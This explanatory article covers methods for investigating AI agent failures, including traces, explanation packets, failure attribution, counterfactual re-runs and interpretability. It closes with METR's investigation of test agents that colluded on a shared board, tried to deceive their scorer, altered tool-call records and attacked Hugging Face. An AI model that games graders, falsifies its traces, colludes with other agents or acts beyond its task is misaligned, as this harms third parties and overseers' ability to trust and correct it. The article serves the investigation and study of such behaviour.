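Suppose the airline opts in to everything. The developer can read the fare record, the false note, the search and the booking in order, and find the mistake by comparing the note with the record. She still can't tell why the agent wrote the note. The customer's remark came before it, but so did the agent's instructions and the fare record, and the trace doesn't show which of them led the agent to write it.

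Greptime lists "reasoning tokens" among the additions in the latest of the five versions. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes. A count of them would show that the model wrote a lot of reasoning before the note, but not what it wrote. A company that can obtain the chain of thought may also store it, but the hint tests showed that a chain of thought can omit the influence that mattered.

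An auditor may need information from outside the model, such as who authorised an agent to act and under what limits. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that the conventions leave this out, although they identify which agent ran and in which version. The version number helps a developer who is looking for a bug, but an auditor can't use it to find out whether anyone at the airline had allowed the agent to change tickets without approval.

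### The Minimal Explanation Packet

Chaduvula and colleagues argue that an explanation of an agent should come with the means to check it. They propose a bundle with three parts, which they call the Minimal Explanation Packet:

- Explanation: something a person can read, such as an account that links the agent's reasoning to its actions.
- Linked evidence: the material behind the explanation, such as the request, tool results, retrieved documents and changes to memory.
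- Verification signals: the results of checks, such as a judge's verdict on whether the agent kept consistent track of the situation, or a comparison with a repeat run.

A packet for the forbidden booking might include the explanation that the agent booked the flight because its notes listed the change as allowed. It would also include the note, the fare record and a warning that the two conflict. An auditor could then confirm the mistake without searching the whole trace. The same format works for a single prediction. A packet for a lending model could contain SHAP scores, the application and its estimated risk, and a measure of how much the scores change when the application changes slightly.

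Comparing the agent's reasoning with its actions also exposes some false accounts, such as a claim to have checked the fare rules when the trace contains no such check. But if the agent never mentions the customer's remark, the comparison won't reveal the omission.

The verification signals are the least developed part of the proposal. For agents, Chaduvula's team relied on verdicts from GPT-5 and reported no repeat runs. The software they used offers little support for changing a step and seeing what happens. A repeat run that ends the same way would only show that the behaviour is stable, since an agent can make the same forbidden booking every time for a reason the packet leaves out. The team also didn't test whether people find faults faster or more often with a packet than with an ordinary trace.

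### Finding the responsible agent and step

Reading every trace takes too long when runs have hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried using language models to find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) calls this automated failure attribution. Its dataset, Who&When, contains logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, some designed by people and others generated by software.

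The dataset has 184 tasks, each labeled with the agent responsible for the failure, the step where it made the decisive error, and the reason in plain language. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the airline run, that would probably be the false note.

The best method for finding the agent that made the mistake was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the step where it happened was right 14.2% of the time. The agent is easier to find partly because there are fewer agents than steps. These results would give a developer a reasonable idea of which agent's actions to check first, but she would still have to find the mistake herself. The tests used models available by early 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

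The labels may also be wrong. Whether an error was decisive depends on what would have happened without it, but the annotators worked from the logs and did not run the corrected versions. If an agent would have failed anyway for another reason, the label is wrong, and the log may not show this.

### Running the agent again

A developer can test a suspected cause by going back to a step, changing one thing and re-running the agent from there. Agents often act differently on each attempt, so she has to run both the changed and unchanged versions many times.

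For the airline agent, a run succeeds if the agent tells the customer that her fare doesn't allow changes and makes no booking. These results are invented:

| Change | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None: the agent continues from its false note | 2 of 20 |
| Step 2: the note now states that the fare does not allow changes | 15 of 20 |
| Step 5 only: a question to the customer replaces the booking | 4 of 20 |

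Correcting the note raises the success rate from 10% to 75%. If the note had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments, according to Fisher's exact test. The agent also regenerates every later step, so the history no longer contains the text from the original run, such as the accepted price, that distorted the leave-one-out scores.

Changing only step 5 gives 4 successes instead of 2, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about two-thirds of the time. A plausible reason for the small effect is that the false note is still in the history, so the agent asks its question and then books the flight anyway.

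The developer now has evidence that the note caused most of the failures, which she couldn't get from the trace alone. The note wasn't the only problem, because 5 of the 20 runs with a correct note still failed. To find out why the agent wrote the false note, she can re-run it from just before step 2 without the customer's remark about earlier changes, and count how often the note still appears. If it becomes rare, the remark was probably a cause, though re-runs test only the causes that someone thinks to test.

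For a fair comparison, the runs with a different step 5 strictly need their own control group, because they start later than the other runs. The control runs should start at that same point and change nothing. The corrected note should also be one that the agent could have written. If the developer replaces the original with "Do not book under any circumstances", she is testing the effect of a stern order rather than an accurate note.

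#### Randomness and cost

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so a single re-run is weak evidence. If an agent fails in 18 of 20 identical runs, a repeat with nothing changed could still be one of the 2 that succeed. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a field for the seed, a number that controls the random choices, but they describe reusing a seed as only making the same result "more likely". The supplier may also have replaced the model since the failure, in which case the developer is testing a different agent from the one that made the booking.

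Twenty runs are enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%, she would need about 200 runs in each group. The total also grows with the number of steps, so twenty re-runs for each part of a 97-part history would come to 1,940, before any control groups. Automated attribution could reduce the number of re-runs by suggesting a few steps to test first. It doesn't have to be right every time, because the re-runs would expose a wrong suggestion.

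#### Actions that can't be undone

If the developer reran the agent with its real tools, the first group alone could make 18 forbidden bookings. Rerunning an agent that makes payments, sends emails or deletes files carries the same risk. She could block the tools and return the results stored in the trace, but this works only while the agent repeats its earlier calls. After the correction, it might look up the refund rules instead, and the trace would contain no result for that call.

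She therefore needs a simulated booking system that behaves like the real one. If the simulator rejects forbidden bookings that the real system accepts, the agent will seem safer than it is. To return to step 2, she also needs the full text of the history, which OpenTelemetry doesn't store by default. An airline that wants to run such tests after a failure has to decide beforehand to store that text.

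### Looking inside the model

Re-runs can show that the customer's remark led to the false note, but not how the model used the remark. The model might have misread the fare record, perhaps by missing the word "not", or it might have understood the record but given more weight to the customer. The note would be the same in both cases. The airline could fix the first problem with a clearer fare record, while the second might require training the agent to trust records over customers.

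Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behavior from its activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on. They train separate networks, called sparse autoencoders, to break these numbers down into patterns that people can often name. They also search for circuits, which are groups of model components that together carry out a task.

Finding an activation pattern for "changes forbidden" would suggest that the model had encoded the rule, but not that it used the rule when it wrote the note. Chaduvula and colleagues warn that methods that look for concepts this way usually show only a correlation. A stronger test is to alter the activations and check whether the output changes.

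For example, the developer could give the model two versions of the history, one with the customer's remark and one without. If only the version with the remark produces the false note, she can then copy a few activations at a time from the run without the remark into the run with it. If copying one set of activations makes the note correct, that part of the network helped carry the remark's influence. This is a re-run that changes a small part of the computation instead of the text.

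Chaduvula's team write that work on circuits and sparse autoencoders still focuses on "a single inference step", and that for agents it would also have to cover memory, tools and document searches. In the airline run, the model outputs the note as text at step 2 and receives it as part of its input at step 3. The trace records that connection, which the activations from a single step don't show. The developer would therefore use the trace and re-runs to identify step 2 before looking inside the model.

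If several agents use different models, she has to analyse each model separately, and none of these analyses would reveal a wrong entry in the ticket database. She also needs access to the models' internals, and even then the results may be incomplete. Anthropic's researchers could trace only a fraction of Claude's computation, and an agent's history is far longer than a prompt to add two numbers.

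### An investigation of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents did and why.

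Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published version.

#### The records

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought. Most were very long, often millions of tokens. They also had a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI provided start and end times for each transcript but not for individual actions, so the investigators estimated the action times and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. They also interviewed nine researchers.

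The researchers matched messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them, so they could trace how one agent influenced another, which a single transcript might not show. For example, in 9 of 30 randomly sampled runs, the agent had received work that originated with one coordinating agent.

Who&When's labels, which name one responsible agent and one decisive step, would not fit this case well. One agent started the message board, another coordinated much of the work, and hundreds of others decided to take part.

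#### Inferring a motive

METR concluded from the records that the agents seemed mainly to be seeking information about the scorer, the software that graded their work. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described them as breaking in to steal solutions to the test.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way, and many were already confident of this. Within hours of starting the board, they had found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Stolen answers would have been of little use, but information about the scorer could have helped them all. Much of the work on the board before the attack was about deceiving the scorer, and the attack grew out of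 that work.

The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained their answers. An investigator with only the list of actions and the scoring software would have struggled to explain why the agents went to so much trouble. Their messages and chains of thought revealed the false belief. METR's conclusion is better supported than one based on stated reasons alone, because the agents' stated interest in the scorer fits what they spent days working on.

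It is less clear why so many agents joined in. In their reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their "peers". One researcher told METR that the agents' training had sometimes included working with other agents, which might explain their willingness to cooperate. That training may also have produced the inclination the agents described, but its effect was outside the investigation's scope.

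#### How certain METR was

METR presents its answers as preliminary, partly because some records were missing. It estimates that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board during the week of the attack. The agents also exchanged some information outside that board.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had also made the record of a tool call differ from what happened. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out more sophisticated ones. An ordinary trace is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's own account, which is no longer true if the agent can alter the trace. The agents didn't seem to try to disguise their chains of thought. METR isn't sure why, but raises the possibility that the models never learned to hide their reasoning from a scorer because OpenAI tries not to train them on it.

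People could not read that much text in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, and one description made a malicious act sound much more innocent than it was. The investigators checked what they could, but the agents had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

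The results also depended on how the analysis agents applied their instructions. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in altering their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had found about 50%. In addition, about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident it would have detected them.

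The investigators could not re-run the internal research model used by about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They therefore could not return one of these agents to an earlier point, correct its belief about the scorer and count how often it still joined the attack. They also could not examine the model's activations. Even with the model, an accurate re-run would have been difficult, because each agent was responding to messages from hundreds of others.

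METR had previously called for investigations into the motives behind such incidents and how training and deployment produce them. This investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions. To answer the second question, someone would have to run the model under those conditions.
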